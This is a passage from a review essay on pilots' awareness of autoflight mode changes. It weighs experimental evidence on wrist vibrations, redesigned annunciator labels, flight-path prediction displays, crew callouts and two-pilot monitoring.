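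Sklar and Sarter tested a small device that vibrated against the wrist to signal mode changes. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that 21 instructors averaging more than 600 flight hours took part. A third had only the visual display, a third had only the vibration, and a third had both. The pilots with only the visual display noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. The pilots with vibration responded to one event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about one second faster.

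The vibration helped most when the pilots were managing the automation, which is when they have the most other things to look at. But pilots sometimes missed it if they were using the arm with the device on it, for example to move the controls. Ohio State also notes that the aircraft's own vibration could mask the signal.

Both experiments also tested whether the signal could show which of two kinds of change had occurred. The visual signals used different colours, and the vibration came on either the inside or the outside of the wrist. Pilots misidentified one of 576 changes with the visual signals and seven of 168 with the vibration. The 576 include some changes that pilots missed, so the visual signals' error rate among noticed changes was slightly higher, though still tiny.

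These results are good evidence that a vibration can get a pilot's attention when a label does not. The size of the benefit in airline flying is much less certain. Sklar and Sarter had only seven pilots in each group, and reporting mode changes was part of the pilots' job in the experiment. An airline pilot who is not expecting a change might gain more from a vibration, because the label alone would work less well. An airliner also has about 25 modes, while the experiment had only two kinds of change. A pilot who feels the vibration still has to read the label and know what it means.

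### Moving the annunciator

Pilots often look at the mode control panel to check the automation. *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes* (Li, White and colleagues, 2016) tested an FMA placed there, on the glareshield just below the windscreen. The new position was close to the controls pilots use to select modes and away from the moving attitude display.

Only three of the 25 participants were commercial pilots. Eight had private licences, and 14 were engineers with at most ten hours of flying. The researchers discarded six people's eye-tracking data, which left nine participants with the FMA in its usual place and ten with it on the glareshield. Each participant flew short approaches in a 747 simulator while an experimenter changed the mode label with a switch. Participants had to call out the change when they noticed it.

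The evidence for the new position comes from eye measurements, not from how many changes people called out. The average fixation on the FMA lasted 337 milliseconds when it was in the usual place and 279 milliseconds when it was on the glareshield. The paper calls this difference significant in one passage and only a trend in another. "Trend" is more accurate, because individuals varied so much that the standard error of the difference is about 68 milliseconds, which is larger than the 58-millisecond difference.

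Li and colleagues also found larger pupils in the group with the usual position, which they took as a sign of higher workload. But the two groups contained different people, and pupil size varies from person to person and with the light.

Some participants called out changes correctly although the eye tracker had recorded hardly any looks at the FMA, so the eye measurements were a poor substitute for counting detections. These participants may have used peripheral vision, helped by knowing that only three modes could appear. The new position may be better, but this experiment provides little evidence that it is.

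### Green borders around the numbers

To find out whether the automation is controlling airspeed on a Boeing 777, a pilot may have to read the autothrottle label, then read the pitch label, and then check that the autopilot is engaged.

In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) tested a green border that surrounds the airspeed, altitude or heading while the automation is controlling it. The FMA stays where it is, but the pilot can also see what the automation is controlling by looking at the number itself.

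Twenty participants at Cranfield University, with 40 to 11,000 flight hours, watched recordings of a 777 approach to Gatwick with and without the borders. The team added the borders with a video editor, so the two versions were otherwise identical. Participants called out every 10-knot change in speed, every 100-foot change in altitude and every change on the FMA. The table shows the averages. The last two rows are the participants' questionnaire ratings of their workload.

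| Measure | Standard display | With borders |
|---|---|---|
| Mode changes called out | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Length of a fixation (seconds) | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Number of fixations | 74 | 82 |
| Mental demand (rating) | 58 | 51 |
| Effort (rating) | 56 | 48 |

The first row is the most useful because it measures detection. The recording appears to have contained six label changes, which would put the detection rates at about 58% and 80%. The paper reports a p-value of 0.023 for this difference, but its t statistic of 5.6 implies a value far below 0.001. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

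The benefit may still be larger than airline pilots would get. The participants had to read the airspeed and altitude constantly to make their other callouts, so they were already looking where the borders appeared. They could not fly the aircraft or intervene. The instructions also emphasised reporting label changes rather than understanding what the modes did. Li and colleagues describe the result as better situation awareness, but the callouts show only that participants noticed more changes.

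The shorter fixations are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues plausibly take them as a sign of faster processing, but a short look can also mean that a person took in less. In Diez and colleagues' study, Boeing 777 pilots had looked longer at the indications they later recalled correctly.

An earlier experiment with the same kind of border, on a copy of the 777 display, also had 20 participants. Twelve counted as pilots, a group that could include people with only some flight training, and the other eight were aerospace engineering professionals. Across five scenarios, fixations were shorter with the borders and participants reported less workload, but their pupil size did not change reliably. Participants called out mode changes, but the published results do not include a comparison of how many they caught with each display. The standard display also worked well enough when workload was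 low. Each of the two samples included someone with 11,000 flight hours, so the experiments may have shared at least one participant.

A border can also disappear when it could matter most. On Asiana 214, the border around the airspeed would presumably have disappeared once nothing was controlling the speed, and the crew would have had to notice its absence. In Sarter and Woods's 737 experiment, some pilots were slow to notice indications that had disappeared. A border would not have helped much when the descent did not start in the 747-400 study either, because it would probably have looked the same in both VNAV submodes.

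### Alerts for pilots who have not looked

An eye tracker in the cockpit could limit alerts to changes that the pilot has not looked at. Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, built a system of this kind. It stores the value on each display when the pilot last looked at it and compares that value with the current one:

awareness deviation = 1 − e^(−*d*/*c*)

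Here *d* is the difference between the two values, and *c* is a constant that sets how large a difference matters. For airspeed, *c* was 30 knots. If the pilot last saw 300 knots and the speed is now 330, the deviation is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If the deviation stays above 0.6 for two seconds, a computer voice calls out the name of the instrument.

For a label, *d* is 0 if the text is the same and 1 if it has changed. With *c* set to 1, any change the pilot has not looked at would trigger an alert after the delay. Schwerd and Schulte list autopilot modes among the things their system could track, but they tested it on altitude, speed, route, warning lights and message lights.

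Ten pilots flew a simulated fast jet by hand, first without the alerts and then with them. Half were professionals, and the least qualified had only a glider licence. With the alerts on, they kept closer to their target speed. Their altitude errors fell and their route errors rose, but both changes could be due to chance. These results measure how well people flew, so they are more informative than gaze measurements alone. However, the trial with alerts always came second, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

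The lights are the nearest equivalent to a mode label. "Detection" here meant the first look at the right part of the display. The average time to a first look fell from 7.9 to 3.2 seconds for messages and from 4.0 to 1.2 seconds for warnings. The alerts almost certainly did not cause the improvement for warnings, because the system waited five seconds before speaking, and the narrow spread of times in the second trial means that almost every look must have come sooner. The average and spread in the first trial are consistent with pilots taking almost a minute to look at one warning and a normal time to look at the other 19.

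The pilots found the alerts helpful overall but gave them low marks for trust and transparency. Nobody had told them how the system worked, and it sometimes gave spoken alerts when they were flying within the limits. Schwerd and Schulte describe a similar system by Lounis and colleagues (2020), which compared pilots' gaze with a database of normal scanning. That system redirected pilots' attention but did not improve their performance, and it produced false alarms.

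This method would be difficult to apply to the FMA. The tracker's average error was about one degree, and the simulator's indicators were far apart, whereas the FMA and the attitude display on an airliner are close together.

The system also treats pilots as aware of a mode once they have looked at its annunciation. At least nine of the 747-400 pilots looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing about it. The system would have recorded them as aware of the mode as soon as they looked, and would not have alerted them.

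### Too many signals

A signal for every mode change might soon become a nuisance. The pilot in the earlier illustration would feel 3,000 vibrations a year. If almost all of them marked harmless changes, the pilot could easily learn to ignore them.

Signalling only the important changes would help, but the system would have to identify them. As an invented example, suppose that three of the 3,000 changes matter, and that a filter catches all three but also wrongly selects 5% of the others. The pilot would get about 153 alerts, 150 of them unnecessary. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains that when dangerous events are rare, a system that seldom misses one will produce many false alarms. In some air traffic control systems that predict conflicts between aircraft, more than half the alarms may be false. People respond less readily as false alarms become more common.

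Sarter replies that a signal need not demand attention the way an alarm does. If it carries a little information about the change, the pilot can decide from the signal alone whether to look at the annunciator. Using different colours for the visual signals and different positions on the wrist for the vibrations was a step towards this, and neither kind of signal interfered with the pilots' other tasks. This reasonably answers the worry about distraction, but a simulator session cannot show whether pilots would still pay attention to the vibrations after a year of feeling them for harmless changes.

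Manufacturers can also use stronger signals for more serious changes. Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* describes a display that shows an ordinary change from armed to active in inverse colours for ten seconds. If the system falls back to a basic mode because it has lost the data it needs, the label flashes amber. The FAA's guidance, as Rosenkrans describes it, suggests a sound when the autopilot is holding an unusual control input, for example to compensate for ice on the wings. The sound warns the pilot before the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects. Professional pilots in the earlier border experiment strongly opposed having a voice announce mode changes.

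Borders carry a different risk, because pilots might check the border and neglect the number inside it. A border around the airspeed shows only that the automation is controlling the speed, so it would look the same if the pilot had set the wrong target. Li and colleagues warn that borders could distract pilots or make other information less noticeable, and that habits learned on one display could cause errors on another.

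Li and colleagues' gaze data partly address this. With the borders, participants looked mostly at the numbers, while on the standard display their gaze was scattered around the FMA. But a person can look at a number without checking whether it is right. Participants called out speed and altitude throughout the experiment, so comparing the accuracy of those callouts with and without borders would have tested this directly. Li and colleagues do not report that comparison.

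## Do displays that explain the automation's behaviour help?

Some 747-400 pilots looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing about it, so a brighter label would not have helped them. Since the 1990s, several teams have instead tried to show pilots what the aircraft is doing and what it will do next, so that they do not have to infer it from the mode name.

Pilots generally understood the automation better with these displays, or at least believed they did. Only one of the designs, a side view of the flight path, appears to have reached airline service, and it lacked the mode predictions that an early prototype included.

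### Labels that name the behaviour

The most detailed test of new labels used the MD-11, an airliner whose equivalent of VNAV is called PROF. In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998) began by surveying 203 MD-11 pilots at FedEx. This appears to be the survey that Sherry and colleagues later cited, although Feary and colleagues reported that 64% of pilots had seen the aircraft slow too early, not 78%. Only 59% said they usually or always used the flight mode annunciator (FMA) to monitor the automation, compared with 98% for the speed scale and 94% for the altitude scale.

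The MD-11's FMA showed a speed target, the word PITCH or THRUST to indicate which was controlling the speed, and an altitude target with a label such as IDLE. PROF chose these settings using 289 rules, and pilots had to infer PROF's goal from the settings.

Two kinds of descent illustrate the problem. In the first, air traffic control has kept the aircraft at its cruising altitude for too long, so it is above the most efficient path down. PROF descends at a higher speed, about 10 knots below the limit, to get back to the path quickly. In the second, the path was too steep and the aircraft has become too fast. PROF holds the speed steady until the aircraft meets the path, which becomes shallower lower down.

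In both cases the engines idle and the elevator controls the speed, so the old FMA showed the same words. The new version named the behaviour instead.

| Situation | Existing FMA | Redesigned FMA |
|---|---|---|
| Descent started late | 355 PITCH, NAV1, IDLE 14000 | 355, NAV1, LATE DESCENT 14000 |
| Path too steep | 340 PITCH, NAV1, IDLE 14000 | 340, NAV1, DESCENT OVERSPEED 14000 |

A pilot who reads LATE DESCENT can expect the higher speed and has a reason to check whether the aircraft will still meet its next altitude limit. The other labels were CLIMB, CRUISE, DESCENT and EARLY DESCENT, plus separate labels for levelling off partway through a climb and partway through a descent.

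### The Portland to Seattle test

Feary and colleagues divided 27 MD-11 pilots into three groups. The first flew with the existing FMA and had no extra training. The second also flew with the existing FMA, but took a computer course of about two hours on PROF's logic the night before. The third took the same course, illustrated with the new labels, and flew with those labels. No group flew with the new labels without taking the course.

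Each pilot flew from Portland to Seattle in a simulator with no motion or outside view. An experimenter acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, and asked the pilot to keep the aircraft in PROF for as long as possible. The experimenter stopped the simulator eight times. At each stop, the pilot identified on paper where the speed and altitude targets came from and what the aircraft was doing, then answered the same questions for the next event. The pilot also used sliding scales to predict what the FMA would read next. The displays stayed on throughout, so the questions relied less on memory than the stop-and-quiz method that Sarter and Woods criticized.

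The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | New labels and course | Course only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the next FMA | 91 | 86 | 79 |
| Describe the current situation | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| – aircraft's behaviour only | 83 | 70 | 60 |
| Describe the next situation | 83 | 77 | 79 |
| – altitude target only | 96 | 79 | 64 |

The group with the new labels did best on every measure, even though its pilots had the least experience on the MD-11. They averaged 604 hours, compared with 1,022 for the pilots who took only the course and 1,672 for those who had neither. The course alone made no statistically significant difference, but each group had so few pilots that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

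Two groups took the course, so the best estimate of what the labels added is the difference between their scores, which is 5 to 10 percentage points on the three overall scores. Some of that difference may come from the test itself. For the sliding scales, pilots with the new FMA had to choose one behaviour label, while pilots with the old FMA had to choose two control modes. The answer sheets also used the new behaviour names, which those with the old FMA had to translate. Feary and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

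The altitude question is less affected because it asked where a target came from, not what a behaviour was called. The new labels had their largest advantage over the course alone on this question, 96% against 79%, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The group with the new labels differed significantly only from the group that had neither the labels nor the course.

The table's 79% for the untrained group looks wrong and may be a misprint. Feary and colleagues state that pilots who took the course averaged higher than the untrained group on every measure, but the table gives the pilots who took the course only 77%. For the 79% to be right, the untrained pilots would also have had to beat the group with the new labels by about ten points on the other two questions about the next situation, if all three counted equally.

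The new labels also had a drawback, because they removed PITCH and THRUST. Several pilots missed having those words, which showed how the system was controlling the speed. Feary and colleagues thought a later version could restore them, and that seems important. In the Turkish and Asiana crashes, the crews needed to know that nothing was maintaining their speed, and a label such as DESCENT could have been correct without showing that.

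The test also covered only fully automatic flight. Feary and colleagues considered flight more troublesome when the pilot sets some targets and the computer sets others, but they left this mixed operation for later research. Asiana 214 was not in fully automatic flight, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases like it.

### A side view of the flight path

Early glass cockpits showed the route on a map but had no equivalent picture of the climb and descent, so pilots had to imagine the vertical profile from numbers and mode labels.

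Vakil tried to provide this picture in a 1996 MIT master's thesis, *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*. The idea came partly from the 184 reports of trouble with automation mentioned earlier. In Feary and colleagues' breakdown by cause, a fifth of the reports involved failing to detect or anticipate a mode change, and 46% involved data entry mistakes. A side view might help with both, because a wrongly entered altitude produces a visibly wrong path.

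Besides drawing the path, Vakil's prototype displayed the current mode, the modes that would follow, and the consequences of each change. It predicted the changes from the stored flight plan and the limits at which the automation would intervene, for example to prevent the aircraft from flying too fast.

Airline pilots tested the prototype on a simplified simulator in seven scenarios based on known problems. In one, strong winds caused VNAV to switch from following the path to controlling speed. In another, the system failed to capture the selected altitude. A third reproduced the loss of the descent-path signal that had caught out pilots in Sarter and Woods's 737 experiment.

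The display significantly improved performance in some types of scenario and did not harm it in any. Ratings of how well the pilots understood the situation also improved. Where another display already gave the relevant information explicitly, the new one made no measurable difference. This suggests that it helped by supplying information the other displays did not give explicitly, and not simply because pilots find pictures easier than text.

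According to Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, in *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*, the vertical situation display became an option on the 737 in 2003, for both new and existing aircraft, and is now an option on the 777, 787 and Airbus A350. It shows the stored plan and a line extending in the aircraft's current direction of movement. It does not show upcoming mode changes, even when the system has information that one is due.

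A side view of this kind would probably not have been enough for the 747-400 pilots whose descent did not start. During the cruise they would have seen the planned path sloping down ahead, with no indication that the aircraft would not follow it.

### Showing the next five minutes

NASA's trajectory prediction system adds this missing information. It calculates where the aircraft will go over the next five minutes if nobody changes anything, based on the automation's settings, the wind and the aircraft's performance. The same map and side view show the planned path as a magenta line and the predicted path as a green line. A green circle labelled with the name of the new mode marks where a mode will change. In the earlier climb to 14,000 feet, for example, a pilot could see where altitude capture would begin while the FMA still read FLC.

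NASA first tried the system in simpler simulators. *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, lists two further studies, one completed in 2016 and one, of an improved version, in February 2019. The test described here was probably the 2019 study. Ten crews from three US airlines flew arrivals to New York's Kennedy airport in NASA Langley's full-motion simulator, which had displays like those of the 787.

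The most informative part was a routine instruction from air traffic control, at the start of the descent, to slow to 250 knots immediately. The flight plan had called for the aircraft to descend at about 290 knots with the engines at idle, then slow down shortly before the CAMRN waypoint, which it had to cross at 11,000 feet and 250 knots.

With its engines already at idle, the aircraft had to descend less steeply to slow down. This left it above the planned path, and it seemed likely to cross CAMRN too high. The ordinary side view reinforced this impression by projecting the shallow descent forward. But because the aircraft had slowed early, it could lose height over the distance the plan had reserved for slowing, and would meet both limits without help from the pilots.

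Without the prediction, all the pilots extended the airbrakes to force the aircraft back onto the path. The prediction let them see that the green and magenta lines met at CAMRN, so they could leave the automation alone. Fuel use differed by 500 pounds on this short segment.

This is better evidence than a favourable rating, because the display affected what pilots did. However, the pilots had already encountered the same arrival and controller instruction in a training video and a practice flight, so some may have remembered that the airbrakes were unnecessary. Etherington and colleagues also report that many pilots quickly forgot about the system when their workload increased and went back to using the airbrakes. They expect more training and daily use to solve this, and that might work, but pilots are also most likely to miss a mode change when they are busy.

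The pilots liked the system, rating its acceptability slightly above 6 out of 7. Its usability scores of 81.5 and 85 out of 100 for the two crew roles count as excellent on the scale used. The pilots reported no extra workload. Some found the mode names on the map unnecessary, and the researchers recommended keeping only the green line there.

NASA did not design a failure or trap to test the prediction system, so the study did not measure whether pilots would catch an unexpected mode. The 747-400 team's VNAV ALT event would have been a good test. The green line would presumably have stayed level past the top of descent while the magenta line sloped down. With the five-minute prediction limit, however, pilots could have seen this only late in the cruise.

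### Boeing's redesign and Mumaw's "Plan B"

Boeing's researchers considered replacing the interface altogether. Boorman and Mumaw set out principles for a new one in a 2004 conference paper, and an experimental evaluation followed in 2006.

Mumaw (2021) later wrote in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that a handful of new designs had removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. Mumaw presumably counted Boeing's among these designs. Yet the interfaces on the newest airliners had changed little.

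Mumaw's alternative was an "interpreter display", which would show in a simple graphical form what the autoflight system was doing and what it would do next. The existing modes, FMA and controls would stay, and airlines could add the display to aircraft already in service.

An additional display avoids the difficulty of replacing an established interface, but it gives pilots one more thing to look at. Pilots spend little time looking at the FMA, even though it is on the screen they watch most. An additional display might get even less attention, unless pilots found it useful enough to consult instead of the FMA.

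Mumaw reported initial evaluation work, crediting help from the University of Iowa and NASA Langley. Several of the same people had worked on an earlier Langley simulator study, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues' (2020) *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations*. It compared a 787-like cockpit with two additions, an "Automation Does What?" display for awareness of the flight path and a display of which automated functions were in use. The first has much the same purpose as the interpreter display and may be a version of it.

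Etherington and colleagues evaluated the two additions through guided discussion and pilots' comments. Such comments can reveal confusing symbols or missing information early, but they are weaker evidence of understanding than the scores from the MD-11 experiment, because a pilot can like an explanation and still predict the next mode wrongly.

### How much changed on newer airliners

Mumaw's claim that interfaces have changed little can be checked. In *Information Management on the Flight Deck of Highly Automated Aircraft*, written for the FAA, Sarter (2024) compared an older and a newer airliner from both Boeing and Airbus. They were the Boeing 737-500 (in service from 1990) and 787 (2011), and the Airbus A320 (1988) and A350 (2015).

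The FMA shows the same kinds of mode in the same place on both Boeings. The only layout difference Sarter describes is that the autopilot's status moved from beside the roll mode to below it.

The Airbus FMA kept its five columns. The A350 added a mode called TCAS, in which the autopilot flies a manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft, and it also shows information about the automatic brakes on the FMA. Sarter's team did not have the official Airbus manuals and worked from public material, so it may have missed smaller changes, but it would probably have noticed a move to labels like LATE DESCENT.

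Other parts of the cockpit changed a great deal. The 787 has five large screens that pilots can rearrange, a small map below the main flight display, electronic checklists, a touchpad and two head-up displays. Both newer aircraft have the side view of the flight path. In Sarter's interviews, aviation professionals considered the side view very beneficial because pilots no longer had to work out the vertical path in their heads. But Sarter warns that there is very little systematic evidence of how any of these changes affect pilots' performance.

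The comparison therefore supports Mumaw's position on the FMA, but not on the cockpit as a whole. Manufacturers added new views of the flight path but left the mode labels largely unchanged.

### Why the labels stayed

Mumaw attributes the lack of change to economics, citing common type ratings, certification risk and training costs. A type rating is the qualification a pilot needs to fly a particular type of airliner. When regulators judge two models similar enough, pilots can fly both under a common rating, which saves the airline training time and makes its crews easier to schedule. A new set of modes or labels could jeopardize the common rating. The manufacturer would also have to convince regulators that the new design was safe, when they have already approved the old one.

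Technical difficulty seems a less likely reason, at least for the labels. Feary and colleagues put their labels on the simulator's display by changing the display software and running one additional wire from the flight management computer. Honeywell and Boeing employees were among the authors, so the industry also knew about the idea. Approving the same change for an aircraft in service would have been far more work.

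Touchpads, head-up displays and electronic checklists also require certification and training, so those costs alone do not explain the pattern Sarter found. Manufacturers evidently thought these products were worth it. Head-up displays, for example, can allow landings in worse visibility, and an airline can count the cancellations and diversions this prevents. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often missed or misunderstood modes cause trouble, so the financial benefit of better labels is much harder to estimate.

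Adding a display is probably also easier than replacing one. An airline can buy the side view as an option, and a pilot who ignores it can fly as before. New mode labels would affect every manual, callout and training course that uses the old ones. Pilots may not have pushed hard for the change either. Some of the FedEx pilots in the 1998 survey said they liked the existing FMA and had no problems with it.

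Boeing's plans for its next airliner, the 777-9, are consistent with the part of Mumaw's account about commonality. Boeing states in *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026) that it designed the cockpit for a high level of commonality with the 777 and 787. The enhancements it lists are touchscreens, optional dual head-up displays, a more comfortable seat, and a control and indicator for the folding wingtips. The list does not include new mode labels or a display that explains the automation.

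The 777-9 has at least had unusually extensive testing with pilots. More than 200 airline pilots tested it over three years, in about 70 scenarios. In the last phase, crews flew full or partial flights and dealt with malfunctions without knowing what Boeing was testing. Tests like these could reveal mode confusion if the scenarios included situations that provoke it, but in its account Boeing describes only system malfunctions, which it says the crews handled appropriately.

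A 2026 upgrade to the 737 MAX addresses a different problem. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes new monitors and a switch that lets pilots silence a false stall warning.

Aviation Today's *Boeing rewrites the cockpit playbook as regulators tighten the screws* (2026) reports a more ambitious aim, which it calls "explainable automation". Pilots would be able to trace, understand and override every automated action. Feary, Vakil and Mumaw had a similar aim, but the article quotes no named Boeing engineer and describes no change to the FMA.

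## Do callouts and a second pilot catch missed changes?

Each pilot has a flight mode annunciator (FMA), so one pilot can catch a change that the other misses. Airlines use callouts to make this more reliable. The pilot who sees a label change says the new mode aloud, and the other pilot checks the label and confirms it. In the climb to 14,000 feet, for example, one pilot would say "ALTS" when capture began, and the other would look at the FMA and confirm.

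A second pilot probably does catch some missed changes, but fewer than one might hope. Crews leave out many callouts when they are busy, and both pilots can be occupied with the same thing. A missing callout does not necessarily mean the crew was unaware of the mode, because pilots may know it without having looked at the label or mentioned it.

Callouts only work if the pilot checks the display before speaking. A pilot who presses a button and names the mode it should produce is announcing an intention, and the other pilot may mistake this for a reading of the display. An NTSB safety alert about callouts made by rote cites a Boeing 737 that crashed after takeoff from Douala, Cameroon. The captain had called out "command", believing the autopilot was on, but it had not engaged and the aircraft continued to roll.

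### What two independent pilots could achieve

The 747-400 pilots failed to look at about a third of mode changes within 20 seconds. Suppose that each pilot in a crew misses 35% and that one pilot's misses have nothing to do with the other's. The chance that both miss a given change is then:

0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.12

A second pilot would therefore catch about two thirds of the changes the first missed. But if both pilots always missed the same changes, the crew would still miss 35% of all changes, the same as one pilot alone.

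The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a difficult approach or a long radio message can occupy both pilots at once. As an invented example, suppose that half of all changes come at quiet moments, when each pilot misses 10%, and half at busy moments, when each misses 60%. Each pilot still misses 35% overall, but the chance that both miss a change is now:

½ × 0.10² + ½ × 0.60² ≈ 0.19

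This is 50% higher than the first estimate, even though neither pilot influences the other. If one pilot's gaze also tends to follow the other's, the figure rises towards 35%.

### Six crews and 512 mode changes

The 2006 eye-tracking study by Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker also recorded what crews said. Six 737 crews made 12 flights, totalling about 12 hours. Dekker summarised the results in the report on the Turkish Airlines crash.

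There were 512 mode changes, or about 43 an hour. The airline's procedure required crews to look at the label and then make a callout, but they did this for only 29 of the changes (6%). Some pilots looked and said nothing, and others spoke without looking. The FMA itself prompted only 4% of callouts, and a quarter of those did not use the official wording.

The 6% includes only changes for which the crew did two things in the right order. Crews may have noticed, or even mentioned, some of the other 94%.

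The finding that nobody looked at 40% of changes is more useful here. Dekker writes that the "flight crews" never saw these changes, which suggests that neither pilot looked. If so, two pilots did no better than the single pilots in the 747-400 study, and much worse than the 12% calculated above. If the two pilots missed changes independently, each would have to miss about 63% for both to miss 40% (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40). Either the 737 pilots looked at the FMA much less than the 747-400 pilots did, or the two members of a crew tended to miss the same changes. We can't tell which from this comparison because the studies used different aircraft and flights.

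### Callouts dropped under workload

Some of the 737 flights in Björklund's study included a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Only one copilot made a mode callout during this manoeuvre, and no captain did. The crews made too few callouts for a statistical test of the effect of workload, but a later study by Goteman and Dekker (2007) had more data.

According to Dekker, that study covered 19 flights. Crews omitted four or five mode callouts per flight, or 15% of the total. When expert observers rated the workload as high, crews did not call out 21 of 40 mode changes (53%). If those 40 were all the high-workload changes across the 19 flights, crews omitted about 12% of callouts the rest of the time.

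Crews dropped mode callouts before other callouts, and they did not make up for a dropped callout later. Their communication with air traffic control did not suffer. This is a reasonable order of priorities, since controllers expect an answer, but it means callouts are least reliable when both pilots are most likely to have missed the change.

The crews omitted 19% of callouts for lateral modes, 17% for vertical modes and 6% for autothrottle modes. The low rate for autothrottle modes is somewhat reassuring, because those modes were central to the Turkish and Asiana crashes. However, these are averages over ordinary flights, so they are little guide to what crews do on the rare occasions when the annunciator shows a mode they did not expect.

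Crews made 85% of their callouts in this study, while Björklund's crews followed the procedure only 6% of the time. The results differ partly because Goteman and Dekker counted what pilots said, whether or not they had looked. Björklund's crews also seem to have spoken less. The airlines may have had different procedures, and pilots may be more careful about callouts when an observer is listening for them.

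A pilot can call out a mode from memory after pressing its button, as the captain at Douala did with the autopilot. Without eye-tracking data, we cannot tell how many of the callouts in the 85% were readings of the FMA. The figure therefore doesn't show that at least one pilot noticed at least 85% of the changes, although that would fit the calculation for two independent pilots.

### What a missing look or callout proves

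These results have two common interpretations. One is that crews fail to monitor the display that manufacturers describe as the only reliable source of mode information. The other is that crews track the mode in other ways, so they may know it even when they don't look at the display or make a callout.

Dekker favours the second. Björklund's crews seemed to rely more on the mode control panel, where they made their selections, than on the FMA. Dekker also suggests that pilots use mode callouts mainly to coordinate with each other rather than to detect changes. If so, they might reasonably skip a callout when they have already discussed what the aircraft is about to do. Dekker co-authored both callout studies, so this is not an independent assessment.

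The Turkish Airlines approach shows why counting official callouts can be misleading. As the aircraft descended from 4,000 feet, its modes changed eight times, counting modes that were only armed. The crew called out one change, "localizer capture", and made remarks that accompanied three others, such as confirming the heading they had selected. A strict count would give them one out of eight, although they talked about four. (The airline required crews to check mode changes but not to call them out.)

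Mumaw and Billman report from interviews that pilots generally have a strong expectation of what a display will show before they look at it. For example, a pilot who has just selected a heading and feels the aircraft start to turn has good reason to believe that the heading mode is on.

However, these other sources of information can all be consistent with a mistaken belief, as they were at first on the Turkish flight. When RETARD appeared, the captain was probably entering settings on the panel, and Dekker thinks the first officer may have been watching the captain's hands to work out what the captain intended. Neither pilot was likely to be looking at the part of the display where the label appeared.

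So the two interpretations may both be right, for different changes. Usually the new mode is the one the crew wanted, and pilots can track it well enough without the FMA. Tracking the mode this way fails when the mode is wrong but the aircraft behaves as expected for a while. These cases are rare, but a callout would be most valuable in them.

An experiment could test whether crews track modes by means other than the FMA. It would give ordinary two-pilot crews several wrong modes, some of which they could detect from the panel or the aircraft's movement and others only from the FMA. If crews do track modes by other means, those who do not look at the FMA should still correct the first group and miss only the second. If they are not monitoring, they should be slow to correct both. The experimenters would have to judge awareness from the crews' actions, because looks and callouts are the measures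 in dispute.

In two earlier experiments, an experimenter took the place of the second pilot, so neither shows what a real crew would have caught. In one, most of the 747-400 pilots did not correct VNAV ALT, which only the FMA revealed. In the other, Johnson and Pritchett's pilots noticed the steep descent but almost never identified the wrong mode that caused it.

To find out whether callouts themselves help, researchers would also have to tell some crews to call out every change and others to stay silent. Comparing crews who make many callouts with crews who make few would not be enough, because conscientious crews may both make more callouts and monitor better.

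### Whether the two pilots watch different things

A second pilot helps most when one pilot watches what the other neglects. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tested whether crews do this. Seventeen Boeing 737 crews from two large UK airlines flew arrivals into London Heathrow in a full-motion simulator, with both pilots wearing eye-tracking glasses. Each served as pilot flying and as pilot monitoring, once with the autopilot on and once with it off.

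Jarvis analysed 375 seconds of each arrival. The table shows how many seconds, on average, pilots looked at the attitude display and at the navigation display.

| Display and role | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, pilot flying | 213 | 48 |
| Attitude, pilot monitoring | 58 | 40 |
| Navigation, pilot flying | 18 | 52 |
| Navigation, pilot monitoring | 36 | 50 |

With the autopilot on, the pilot flying unsurprisingly looked less at the attitude display, since they no longer had to hold the attitude by hand. The pilot monitoring also looked at it less and so did not compensate. Both pilots looked more at the navigation display instead. With the autopilot on, the two roles did not differ significantly in how much they looked at either display.

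Jarvis suggests that "parallel monitoring", in which both pilots monitor actively but look in the same places, may explain some accidents that investigators have blamed on inadequate monitoring.

Jarvis compared total viewing times, which does not quite show that two pilots miss the same events, because pilots with identical totals could still look at a display at different moments. If both rarely look at the FMA, each will miss many changes, but not necessarily the same ones. To know how often both miss a change, we would need to compare when each pilot looked. Jarvis also did not report on the FMA separately, so applying the result to mode changes requires a further, though plausible, assumption.

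PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* describes an experiment that did find clear differences between the roles. Monitoring pilots scanned broadly while active pilots concentrated on particular instruments, and a computer program could tell the roles apart from 30 seconds of eye movements with about 97% accuracy. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jarvis, who also found that the roles differed when the autopilot was off. The active pilots in the experiment reportedly had to concentrate to keep control of the aircraft, which sounds like flying by hand.

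### A go-around that surprised both pilots

*Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring's Aircraft State Awareness During Go-Around Execution* (Dehais, Behrend and colleagues, 2017), a French study, examined what happens when both pilots suddenly become busy. Twelve crews each flew a night approach to Lyon in a Boeing 777 or Airbus A330 simulator, expecting to land. When they were less than 200 feet above the ground, air traffic control told them to abandon the landing because of traffic on the runway.

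The published procedure was to climb straight ahead to 5,000 feet, but the controller told the crew to turn left to a heading of 340 degrees and level off at 2,500 feet. The pilot monitoring therefore had to answer the controller, enter the new heading and altitude on the mode control panel, and retract the flaps and landing gear in a little over a minute.

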